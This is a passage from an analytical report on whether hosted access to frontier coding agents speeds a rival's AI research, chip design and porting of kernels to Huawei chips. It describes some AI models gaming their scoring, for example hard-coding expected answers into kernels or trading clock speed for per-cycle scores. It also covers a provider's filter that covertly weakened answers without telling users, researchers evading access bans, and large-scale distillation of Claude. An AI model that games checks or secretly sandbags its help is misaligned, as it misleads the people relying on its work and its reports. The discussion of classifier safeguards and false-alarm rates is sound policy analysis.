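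His figures suggest why good agents might not have produced much visible progress. If the chips train models for four months of a six-month round and people spend the other two preparing data and code, agents that halved the preparation time would shorten the round to five months. ByteDance would then work 1.2 times as fast but still take two months longer than Google for each round.

### What else changed at the same time

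The gap did not clearly close while Chinese researchers were using Claude. Between 2025 and late 2026, measurements of it moved by a few months in either direction, depending on the test. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations showed Chinese models behind throughout the past year. These results reflect the combined effect of everything that changed, and Claude was only one part of that.

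Shortages of chips and money were widening the gap. Lambert found that every developer wanted more Nvidia chips and felt held back by the shortage. One developer described a pretraining run so long that Lambert thought an American adviser would have called it reckless, and he inferred that the developer's largest cluster was small. Qian puts Chinese salaries at about an eighth of American levels, and says that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

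Data was another disadvantage, which grew as progress came to depend more on post-training. Lambert had heard that American companies spend over $10 million on a single training environment, a set of tasks with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. Chinese researchers told him that the data they could buy was poor, so they often built environments themselves. Shao heard from a researcher in Beijing that Chinese developers wait two or three months for an American buyer's exclusive contract to run out, then buy the same data at a tenth or a twentieth of the price. An agent can't shorten that wait, but it probably can help build environments, which is largely writing and testing software. This may be where Claude was most useful to a developer with few chips.

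Distillation, by contrast, helped Chinese developers keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to distil the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Both figures come from Anthropic, an interested party, and count exchanges it attributes to distillation rather than everyday coding. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that distillation had spread from research groups into ordinary industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

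The two uses of Claude can overlap. When an engineer asks an agent to repair a training script, the agent speeds up her research, and if her company keeps the record, the same work can later become training data. Lambert told Shao that he did not know how much of the alleged distillation came from abuse of Anthropic's systems and how much from paying customers' normal use. Even someone with access to the records therefore could not separate the effect of the coding agent from that of copying by counting exchanges.

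By a rough estimate, distillation alone could explain how far Chinese developers have caught up. IFP expects America's advantage in compute to produce a 13-month lead. If distillation closes about half of that, about six and a half months remain, close to the lag that ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours reported in December 2026. On these figures, coding agents did nothing to narrow the gap, but the estimate is much too rough to rule out a contribution of a month or two. It also would not capture any speedup that was equal on both sides.

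The delay between research and release also makes Claude's effect harder to isolate. If ByteDance takes six months for one round of training, whatever its researchers gained from Claude in the spring would show up in models from the end of the year. By then the United States had tightened its chip rules and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, which could also have affected those models.

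Nobody observed these developers working without American coding agents. Claude Code had been available for half a year before the ownership rule, so their use of it had no clear starting date, and a researcher who lost Claude could switch to Copilot or Codex.

### Three readings

The same flat gap fits three different accounts of what Claude did for these developers.

On the first account, access to Claude had no effect on the rate of progress. Researchers liked the tool and wrote more code with it, but either the extra code did not lead to better models or their own companies' agents would have worked just as well.

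The second explanation is that a shortage of chips hid a real gain. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, agents raise research output by 29 per cent for a developer with half the leader's chips per researcher. If its compute for experiments then falls by a quarter, its output returns exactly to the level before agents. Without agents, output would have fallen by 18 per cent. This can happen even if the developer loses no chips, because if useful tests have to grow by a third to keep up with larger models, the same cluster runs a quarter fewer of them.

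On the third account, Claude kept the gap from growing as American developers sped up with their own agents. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and the leader worked at 1.2 times its old speed when it did the research the follower is doing now. If the follower also reaches 1.2 by using Claude, it stays six months behind. If it would have reached only 1.1 with its own tools, the gap would have grown to seven months after a year. An observer would see the gap stay the same with Claude and could easily conclude that access had no effect.

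These accounts differ in what they predict for developers that lose Claude and for those that keep it:

| Reading | A developer that loses Claude while its chip supply stays the same | Developers that keep Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Does as well as those that keep it | Their position depends on chips, data and distillation alone |
| Masked by chips | Falls behind those that keep it | Those with a secure chip supply gain on the leader, and those without it do not |
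| Kept the gap from growing | Falls behind those that keep it | Most stay about level with the leader, and gain little even when chips are plentiful |

The testimony counts somewhat against the first reading. Researchers with free use of their employers' models chose Claude even though it was against Anthropic's rules, and Zhang, who had worked with both, thought the difference was large. But their choice shows what they believed, and they could have been wrong about Claude's effect on their output. Even if they were right, a lack of chips could still have delayed their companies' models.

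Zhang's and Lambert's explanations for the gap fit the second reading best, since both rank chips among the main causes. The delays to Chinese releases in November 2026 fit it too, but stronger safeguards against distillation in the same months could also have caused them. The third reading requires that American developers sped up noticeably, which nobody has yet measured reliably.

The episode places a limit on how much access can have helped. If Claude had made a developer that was six months behind work 50 per cent faster than the leader had at the same stage, with nothing else changing, the gap would have closed within a year. The gap did not close, so either the advantage was much smaller or shortages of chips and data cancelled it. An advantage of 10 per cent would have cut the gap by 1.2 months in a year, which could easily have gone unnoticed because estimates of the lag in 2026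 range from about three to ten months.

### Alibaba as a comparison

Alibaba's ban could in principle help decide between the readings, because it took Claude away from one large developer on a known date. If Alibaba's models had then fallen behind those of Chinese rivals with similar resources, that would be evidence against the first reading.

In practice, comparing Alibaba with its rivals is a poor test. Anthropic was tightening its own controls in the same weeks, so the rivals may have lost access too. Alibaba had also just been accused of distillation, and if it cut back on that as well, its models would suffer for a different reason. It relies more than some rivals on data centres abroad, which the November chip rule affects. No outsider knows how strictly the company enforced the ban on its AI researchers.

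The switch to Qoder may have helped Alibaba by giving it more useful feedback on its own tool. Zhang thought the gap was growing mainly because American companies learn from their many users, while people rarely trust Chinese models with important work, so those models get little useful feedback. Alibaba's engineers had been taking some of their hardest coding problems to Anthropic. After the ban they took them to Alibaba's own tool, which would slow them down at first but could improve the tool later. A follower might fall behind for a few months after losing access and then recover part of the loss. A comparison made too early would then overstate how much Claude had helped.

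Better evidence would have to come from inside a company. Alibaba could compare how many experiments each researcher completed before and after 10 July, and how many improvements reached the next model, adjusting for how many chips each team had. Teams whose chips had always been fully booked would probably show little change, so the agent's effect would be clearest in teams with chips to spare.

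Authorised access would probably have a larger effect than the use described here. Developers evading a ban can lose the tool at any time, which discourages their companies from building research around it. The hypothetical recipient would have a two-year contract, and could connect the provider's agent to its clusters and train all 500 researchers to use it. The Chinese experience therefore suggests a minimum for the effect of the offer, but that minimum could be close to zero or worth a month or two of the lead every year.

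## Whether access speeds up chip design

If a shortage of chips limits what the recipient's researchers gain from an agent, the recipient could use the agent to ease the shortage by designing better chips or getting more work out of the ones it has. The hypothetical offer allows both, because it covers the recipient's companies and ministries as well as its AI developers. Anthropic includes AI chip design in the category of work it restricts.

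How much extra compute would help depends on how well labour can replace it. The developer in the earlier case has half the leader's chips per researcher, and its agents have tripled its research labour. If its chips did 20 per cent more work, its research output would rise by about 17 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but by only 6 per cent at an elasticity of 2. So the recipient has the most reason to use its agents on hardware when labour replaces compute poorly, because the agents then add the least to its research directly.

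Bringing a leading chip to market takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report by Verkor, which builds chip-designing agents. The work starts with architecture, followed by circuit code, verification, physical layout and manufacture. The finished chip then needs software before anyone can train a model on it.

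### Architecture and circuit code

The architecture of an AI chip sets how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory sits close to them, and how data moves between the two. Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog, and software converts this code into logic gates. Writing the hardware code is the step that looks most like ordinary programming, but models have had much less of this code to train on. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, counted 1.91 million samples of Verilog in public code, compared with 80.6 million of Python.

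Google has used its AlphaEvolve agent to help design its own AI chip, the TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication, removing bits that the circuit did not need. Google's engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily. After checks that the new version still gave correct results, Google added it to an upcoming TPU generation. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a regular tool in TPU design and reports that it found better rules for deciding what a chip's fast memory should keep, in two days instead of months. Google has not published how much faster the TPU became or how much earlier it was ready.

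Other agents have designed or redesigned whole processors, though these were general-purpose and much simpler than a leading AI chip. Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification for a small processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in twelve hours. The design ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 Verkor had asked for, and performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Krishna and his co-authors think experienced architects must still guide such agents. Their agent sometimes treated Verilog as steps that run one after another, although the parts of a circuit work at the same time, and it found its mistakes only when it saw the timing results.

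Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier processors that their group designed automatically. The first took five hours to design and performed similarly to Intel's 486 from the 1990s. The second matched the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor of the 2010s. Neither was designed with a language model, so they are not evidence of what a provider's model would add. The same project also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Verilog. On two standard tests, it did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times its size. A recipient could train a specialized model like this itself.

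The strongest result so far comes from *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), by Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They started from BOOM, an open-source processor core that university researchers had developed for more than a decade. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for bottlenecks, changed the circuit code and tested each new version without human help. In less than a month, the agents made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new core did 85 per cent more work per clock cycle and had a 27 per cent higher clock speed, but it was a third larger. The month does not include the many months the team spent building and testing the agents' set-up.

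The agents improved whatever the set-up measured. At first they were scored only on work per clock cycle, and they produced designs whose clocks ran up to 2.5 times slower, which cancelled the gain. When the scoring changed to real running time, the agents undid some of their earlier features to recover clock speed.

The speed gain was smaller on a modern manufacturing process. Foundries, the companies that make chips for others, share data on their advanced processes only under confidentiality agreements, so the Berkeley team could not show such data to the agents. The team had them design for a decades-old public 130-nanometre process instead. On a commercial 16-nanometre process, the finished design's slowest signal path was about 14 per cent longer than the original core's. Since the design still did 85 per cent more work per cycle, it would be about 1.6 times as fast there.

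Hosted access raises the same problem for chip design as for training code. The provider's agent could design for a modern process only if the recipient sent it the foundry's data, which a foreign foundry might forbid. The recipient could use an open-weight model for that part of the work and leave the planning to the stronger model. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Claude Opus 5.5 or a GPT model coordinated the design of a processor, a Qwen model wrote and analysed the circuits, and people set the goals and approved the work.

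Models look weaker on standard tests than in these projects. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) is a benchmark of 783 problems written by experts. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) reported that frontier models still scored relatively low on it. Many of the problems are small, and 302 of them average 43 lines of code, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). The Berkeley agents worked on a whole core, but they had newer models, several weeks, and a simulator that measured every attempt. A recipient with good simulators and enough servers could expect results closer to Berkeley's than to the benchmark's.

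### Verification

Unlike a software bug, a bug in a chip can't be corrected after release without manufacturing the chip again. Krishna and his co-authors say that each attempt costs tens of millions of dollars, and that verification is often estimated to take more than half of total design spending. If verification takes half of a design team's time and agents make everything else five times faster, the team works only 1.67 times as fast. If agents also double the speed of verification, the team works 2.9 times as fast.

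Agents verify well when they have something to compare the circuit with. Verkor's processor had to match an existing simulator of the same instruction set. When a register held the wrong value, the agent traced the error to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and fixed it.

AI chips are harder to check in this way. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a newer version of the agent designed a circuit that compresses a language model's working memory and does part of its calculations. The agent took 80 hours, starting from a published method that Google had announced only weeks before. The circuit used low-precision arithmetic to save space, so its answers differed slightly from the reference software's. The agent had to trace each difference to find out whether it came from harmless rounding or a bug, and one was a bug. Verkor also had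 too few servers to simulate more than a very short text passing through the model. It checked the layout only for a reprogrammable chip and reported no manufactured version.

Simulations also limited the pace at Berkeley, where one round of changes took about 41 hours, most of it spent on testing. The recipient could run such simulations on ordinary servers, which are easier to buy than AI chips. Commercial verification software is harder to replace. *ChipCraftBrain* left out 187 of the benchmark's problems because they need a simulator made by the American company Cadence. According to a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese chip designers still depend on software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, although Beijing is backing domestic alternatives.

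### Physical layout

Layout software places the gates and memory blocks on the chip and routes the wires between them. Shorter wires save power and let the chip run faster.

Machine learning was applied to this step before coding agents were. Google's AlphaChip learned by trial and error to place a chip's large blocks, and its developers claimed in 2021 that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts. Other researchers disputed this, arguing that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives and had not released enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. Google rejected the criticism. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the system has since laid out more blocks in each of three generations of TPU, with shorter wires than Google's own layout team achieved. That shows that Google finds it useful, but the comparison is Google's own.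 AlphaChip is also a specialised system that access to a coding agent would not include.

Coding agents can also improve layout by rewriting the layout software. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), agents changed the code of an open-source layout tool for reprogrammable chips and adapted it to each design. The best overall improvement was 2.7 per cent, on a score that combined signal delay, wire length and running time. This suggests that engineers had already found most of the possible gains from a general-purpose tool. The result doesn't show that agents could write a replacement for the commercial software that leading chips need.

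Verkor's agent did its layout with open-source tools and a 7-nanometre process that exists only as an academic model, so its result is little evidence about layout for a real factory.

### Manufacture

A foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers in many layers, using light to form the patterns and other machines to deposit and remove material. For an AI chip, another company usually supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The processor and the memory then go into a single package.

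An agent can speed up the calculations behind this work. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. But a factory still needs machines, trained staff and months of trial production, during which engineers reduce the share of faulty chips. Like Collins's laser builders, these engineers rely on knowledge of particular machines, much of which isn't in any manual.

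China is short of all of these. The House committee reports that Chinese factories cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale because the Dutch government has kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of the country since 2019. China has almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory because its main memory maker does not yet mass-produce it. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee wants tighter controls on equipment, so it has an interest in showing that existing controls work. But the shortage is not in dispute, and Triolo, the consultant who spoke to VOA, also says the Chinese chip industry struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

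Better designs would get more performance from each wafer, but a large gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips would remain. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in its fastest number format, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵, and the Ascend's memory is about a fifth as fast as Rubin's. Even if agents improved the Ascend's processor by as much as they improved the Berkeley core, it would still be at least seven times slower than Rubin, and it would be idle for longer while data arrived from memory.

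Buying chips would help Chinese companies more than designing them. The committee cites reports that these companies could receive more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips under licences that the United States began to consider in January 2026. That is twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

### Moving software from Nvidia to Huawei

Better software would let Chinese developers make fuller use of the chips they already have. An AI program consists of operators, such as matrix multiplication, and each operator needs a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. Engineers have spent years writing and tuning kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and a developer that moves its training to Huawei's Ascend chips needs a new kernel for every operator it uses. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is doing this with its own libraries.

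Agents should be good at this work. The CUDA version of an operator gives the correct answer for any input, so a program can check the new kernel against it. The operators are mostly independent, so many agents can work on them at once. *CANN Bench* (2026) points out that each new family of models brings new kinds of operator, and that engineers writing kernels by hand cannot keep up. Each kernel takes care to write because the programmer has to control how data moves between levels of memory, how it is divided into blocks, and when the chip's different processing units run.

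The main difficulty is that models have seen very little code for Huawei's chips. *AgenticCANN* (2026) argues that methods built for CUDA need a model that knows the language well enough to produce a reasonable first attempt, and that models don't know Ascend C, the language of Huawei's kernels, that well. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tested an agent designed for CUDA, using two models, on 53 Ascend operators with 20 test cases each, and the agent completed none of them. With the same two models, KOPE, a system that collects and reuses what it learns on the Ascend chip itself, passed most of the cases.

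Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they translated programs from CUDA into the languages of other chips. OpenAI's o1 nearly always succeeded with AMD's language, which closely resembles CUDA, but failed about half the time with the language of Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker. Their system, which combines a language model with automatic repair of the details, did much better. For Nvidia's chips, *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects several agents' results on a standard test of kernel writing.

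| Task | System | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels for Nvidia chips | Several agents | 81–100% |
| Translating CUDA for AMD chips | OpenAI o1 | 98% |
| Translating CUDA for Cambricon chips | OpenAI o1 | 48% |
| Translating CUDA for Cambricon chips | Zhang and colleagues' system | 92% |
| Writing operators for Huawei chips | CUDA agent with GLM-5.2 | 15% |
| Writing operators for Huawei chips | KOPE with GLM-5.2 | 85% |
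| Writing operators for Huawei chips | KOPE with DeepSeek V4-Pro | 74% |

The tests differ, so only rows for the same task are directly comparable, but they suggest that the obstacle is a lack of examples and documentation, which a developer can supply. The scores overstate how much of the job is done. A correct but slow kernel wastes the chip's capacity, and the few Ascend kernels that the CUDA agent produced ranged from a tenth of the baseline's speed to many times the baseline. Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the kernel, and a developer has to catch this before a training run depends on it.

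Both models in the Huawei tests are open-weight, so a Chinese recipient could do much of this work without the provider's model. A stronger model might write faster kernels or pass the remaining 15 per cent of the tests, but none of these studies compared a leading closed model with an open one on Huawei's chips.

If better kernels made each Ascend chip 20 per cent faster in real training, the gain on a year's output of 200,000 chips would equal 40,000 more chips, with no new factory. Chips already installed would also run faster. Google could expect far less from the same effort. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's models by 1 per cent by making one important kernel 23 per cent faster, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the run. Huawei's software is newer and probably has more slow parts left to fix. The leader also has no need to move its code to a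 weaker chip, so the follower gains more from using an agent for this work.

Kernels are only part of a training system. A large run also needs thousands of chips to exchange data without errors for weeks, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can do this. Agents may help engineers find the causes of such errors, but a bug that appears once a week on ten thousand chips takes weeks of running time to reproduce. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects developers that have already adapted to domestic chips to have a head start, and he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term.

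### Recipients that have their chips made abroad

Access could matter more to a recipient that designs its own chips and pays a foreign foundry to make them. Such a recipient does not need to master manufacturing, so the labour and cost of design are a larger part of the obstacle. Small states and firms might decide for the first time that they can afford their own chip.

The benefit during the hypothetical two-year agreement would still be modest. Suppose that a new AI chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to reach volume production. Without agents, a chip started at the beginning of the agreement would arrive a year after it ended. If agents halved the design time, the chip would arrive just as the agreement ended. Krishna and his co-authors forecast that teams with agents will finish even the most complex designs in three to six months. If design took six months, the recipient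 would have its new chips for the last six months of the agreement. The forecast comes from a company that sells this service, and its own agent had by then designed nothing close to a leading AI chip. In its second report, the company named human review as the main bottleneck.

A recipient with a finished design also has to compete for production capacity. The House committee reports that the lines that package processors with memory at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading chips, are heavily overbooked. It also reports that all three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory expected demand to exceed supply in 2026. A recipient with a good design but no reserved capacity would wait behind Nvidia and Google.

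For a Chinese chip designer, getting a foreign foundry to accept an order matters more than designing the chip quickly. TSMC made nearly three million processor parts for Sophgo, a Chinese company, which passed them to Huawei for its Ascend 910B chips despite American export controls. Even if each chip needed two parts, they would be enough for well over a million chips, several times what Huawei could make at home in 2025. The United States tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025, but the committee says that some Chinese designers can still have chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors made on 14- or 16-nanometre processes. An agent that could cheaply rework a design to fit under such a limit would help these companies more than one that improved a chip no foundry was allowed to make.

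## Telling AI research from ordinary software work

A provider could avoid most of the effects described so far if its model refused to help with AI research but still helped with everything else. Premise 5 is that no provider can do this. Separating the two is difficult because most AI research is ordinary programming. The researcher in the earlier example spends 20 hours a week writing and fixing code, most of which moves files, starts jobs, reads logs or draws charts. An engineer at a bank writes much the same code. The researcher's code counts as AI research because of what she uses it for, which often can't be determined from the code.

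### Five requests, from clear to unclear

A pretraining pipeline is the easiest case to classify. This software feeds text to the model, splits the training across thousands of chips, and saves progress so that a broken chip does not ruin the run. A weather service that trains a forecasting model on a few hundred chips needs some of the same parts, but only AI developers need all of them on thousands of chips.

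Cluster schedulers decide which jobs run on which machines and when. Universities, banks and film studios all use them, and a request to repair one looks the same whoever sends it. Training a large model requires some unusual features, such as starting one job on thousands of chips at once. A request for those features is better evidence that the customer is doing AI research, though physicists who run large simulations want them too.

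The purpose of a data-cleaning script is even harder to identify. A script that finds near-identical web pages could serve a search engine, a newspaper archive or a pretraining team, and the versions might differ only in the name of a folder. The researcher who suspected that her pretraining data contained too many duplicates began her experiment with this kind of script.

Suppose next that a hospital wants a small open-weight model to summarise discharge letters. Its engineers fine-tune the model on examples written by doctors and test the result. Any provider would want to support this. But a recipient doing AI research would use the same post-training method to improve its own models. Model size doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Zhou and colleagues' agents worked out their training recipe on a model with only 4 billion parameters. A filter on post-training would therefore stop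 the hospital's work unless it exempted small models, and that exemption would also let through research like Zhou and colleagues'.

The hardest case is a safety experiment in which a researcher trains a strong model under the supervision of a weak one, to learn whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. Knowing what the customer wanted the code for would be enough to decide the cases of the script and the hospital, but not this one, because a method that gets good results from poor supervision would also help a developer train stronger models more cheaply.

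### What Anthropic did in June 2026

The best-known attempt to distinguish AI research from ordinary software work came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5 would not answer three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request, would detect these and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

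Anthropic described a fourth kind only in the 319-page system card. The company would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as those about pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. It would not notify users or switch them to another model. According to the original text, which Interconnects reprinted, Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model (pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of it.

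Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card. It expected the model to behave normally otherwise.

The stated reason was a worry about helping less careful developers, which Anthropic had set out in its February Risk Report. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that the ban did little to restrain "the actors most willing to violate these terms". A filter would also apply to those actors.

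The same card contains evidence that the risk was still modest. After extensive internal use, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. A speedup far short of replacement could still matter, but Anthropic had not measured how the use it was restricting affected other companies, and it published no estimate of how much the safeguard would slow them.

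### The objections

Critics protested within hours. Some objected to Anthropic withholding help with AI research at all, and others mainly to the secrecy.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made both objections. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned AI". He also pointed out that Anthropic already had a visible method for the other three kinds of request, and asked why it had not built a classifier for this one too. This difference in treatment was one reason he saw the limits as a way to entrench the company's lead. He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work building models.

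Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. A state that made the hypothetical offer would face similar suspicion. If the recipient discovered that the provider had secretly weakened the model, it would have reason to doubt every other term of the agreement.

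Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic were among the critics. Many of them write the same kind of code as frontier developers, because they train models too. With a hidden safeguard, a researcher whose experiment failed could not tell whether her idea was wrong or Anthropic had weakened the answers. She also couldn't report a false alarm, because she wouldn't know the safeguard had been triggered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* mentions a related worry about academics who benchmark models. Anyone who tried to measure how well Fable 5 does AI research, which premise 1 depends on, would have measured the weakened answers instead.

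Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help. The safeguard's stated target doesn't include such work, so his complaint is a prediction that the filter would affect these researchers by mistake or that Anthropic would widen the target.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. The company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everybody else should be free to. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his argument that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". But it would stop only until a follower used the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that follower instead, and the next follower could overtake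 it in the same way. Howard's rule would spread power more evenly, as he wants, but it would also close the gap that the provider in a bargain is trying to keep.

Mowshowitz partly defends the policy in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Fable 5, even if its motive is partly commercial, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

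### The apology and the visible version

Within two days, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. API customers would get a refusal with a reason, and could set up their own software to send the request to another model.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right, while an invisible one can be narrower and so produce very few false alarms. Making the safeguard visible would therefore cause some innocent users to lose access. A spokesperson told Goldman to expect more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote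 that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

The change only partly satisfied the critics. Lambert praised its speed but did not think it fully restored the trust Anthropic had lost. Willison, a programmer and blogger, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic gave a second reason that week. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the highly optimised software that runs on them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising an adversary's chips. This reason is narrower than the first because it concerns particular countries, while the worry about weaker safeguards applies to any rival developer, including an American one.

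### Where the safeguard stood in the autumn

Anthropic kept the restriction. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, current in October 2026, lists it for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The examples now include writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic does not say which chips it means, but the addition fits the reason it gave in June, and Huawei's Ascend chips would be an obvious candidate. The KOPE tests showed that a developer that lost this help could still write most of its kernels with open-weight models.

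Anthropic has also extended the restriction to a cheaper line of models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and passes flagged requests to Opus 5, which has no classifiers for frontier LLM development.

The newer system cards make all this easy to miss. In June Anthropic gave its new safeguards a section of their own. But in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, the summary and introduction mention only the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and the table of contents has no entry for frontier LLM development. Anthropic (2026) also does not mention the restriction in its summaries of the cards for two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.9 on Anthropic's capability index and Opus 5.5 scores 169.1, so if Sonnet 5.5 has no such filter, the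 one on Opus 5.5 withholds little.

The fallback to an older model limits the filter's effect in a similar way. In the earlier example, an agent made the researcher's 20 hours of coding five times faster, so she worked 1.47 times as fast overall. Suppose that four of those hours go on pretraining pipelines and similar work that the filter catches every time. If the older model makes those four hours four times faster instead of five, she still works 1.46 times as fast overall. If the provider refused the requests outright and she had no other agent, she would work 1.34 times as fast. She would keep most of the gain even then, because the filter does not affect the other 16 hours.

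Counting hours may understate what she loses, though, because catching one fault early in a very large training run can save a week of computing. If the best model is much better than the fallback at spotting such faults, a narrow filter blocks the most valuable help.

### Rare cases and false alarms

A low share of flagged traffic, such as Anthropic's figure of 0.03 per cent, can mean that a filter is precise or that it misses most of what it should catch, depending on how common the real cases are.

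Suppose the provider in the hypothetical offer serves ten million sessions a day, where a session is one conversation or one agent task. If each of the recipient's 500 researchers opens ten sessions a day for frontier AI research, that makes 5,000 sessions a day, or 500 in every million.

Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. In a million sessions, it would flag 450 of the 500 real cases and about 1,000 of the 999,500 others. Only 31 per cent of the flagged sessions would be real cases, because harmless sessions outnumber real ones by about 2,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

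That filter flags 0.145 per cent of sessions, nearly five times the 0.03 per cent that Anthropic expected. If the provider flagged only that expected share, or 300 sessions in a million, it could catch at most 300 of the 500 real cases, or 60 per cent, and only if every flag were correct. To catch even half of them, it could raise at most 50 false alarms, about one per 20,000 harmless sessions.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can replace them with real ones. The company has not published how much frontier development it thinks is done with its models, and it estimated a share of traffic, which may differ from the share of sessions. Its other figure, a ceiling of 0.1 per cent of organisations, is weak evidence of how widely the safeguard reached. If Anthropic had 300,000 organisations as customers, 0.1 per cent would be 300, several times the number of companies that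 train frontier models. The true number could be far lower, but if it was close to 300, the safeguard was reaching well beyond frontier developers.

False alarms are also more likely in machine-learning sessions than in, say, sessions about holiday itineraries, which look nothing like distributed training. Suppose that 10,000 of the million sessions are other machine-learning work, such as the hospital's or the safety researcher's, and that all 1,000 false alarms fall on them. The filter would then wrongly flag one in ten of those sessions, although the provider could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

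As of September 2026, Anthropic reports that its false-alarm rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, and it is confident enough to charge customers for requests it refuses in these categories. That ranking doesn't show how low the rates are, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as a false alarm. In biology, the company intends to block most questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it counts refusing a drug researcher's question on these topics as correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. A filter for AI research could have an equally low false-alarm rate and still block safety researchers if the provider defined the category broadly enough to include them.

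### What a provider can look at

Fable 5's classifiers rely on the content of requests, which usually shows the technique involved, such as splitting a model across thousands of chips, but often not the purpose. They can therefore recognise a pretraining pipeline as AI research, but can't tell whether a data-cleaning script is for AI research.

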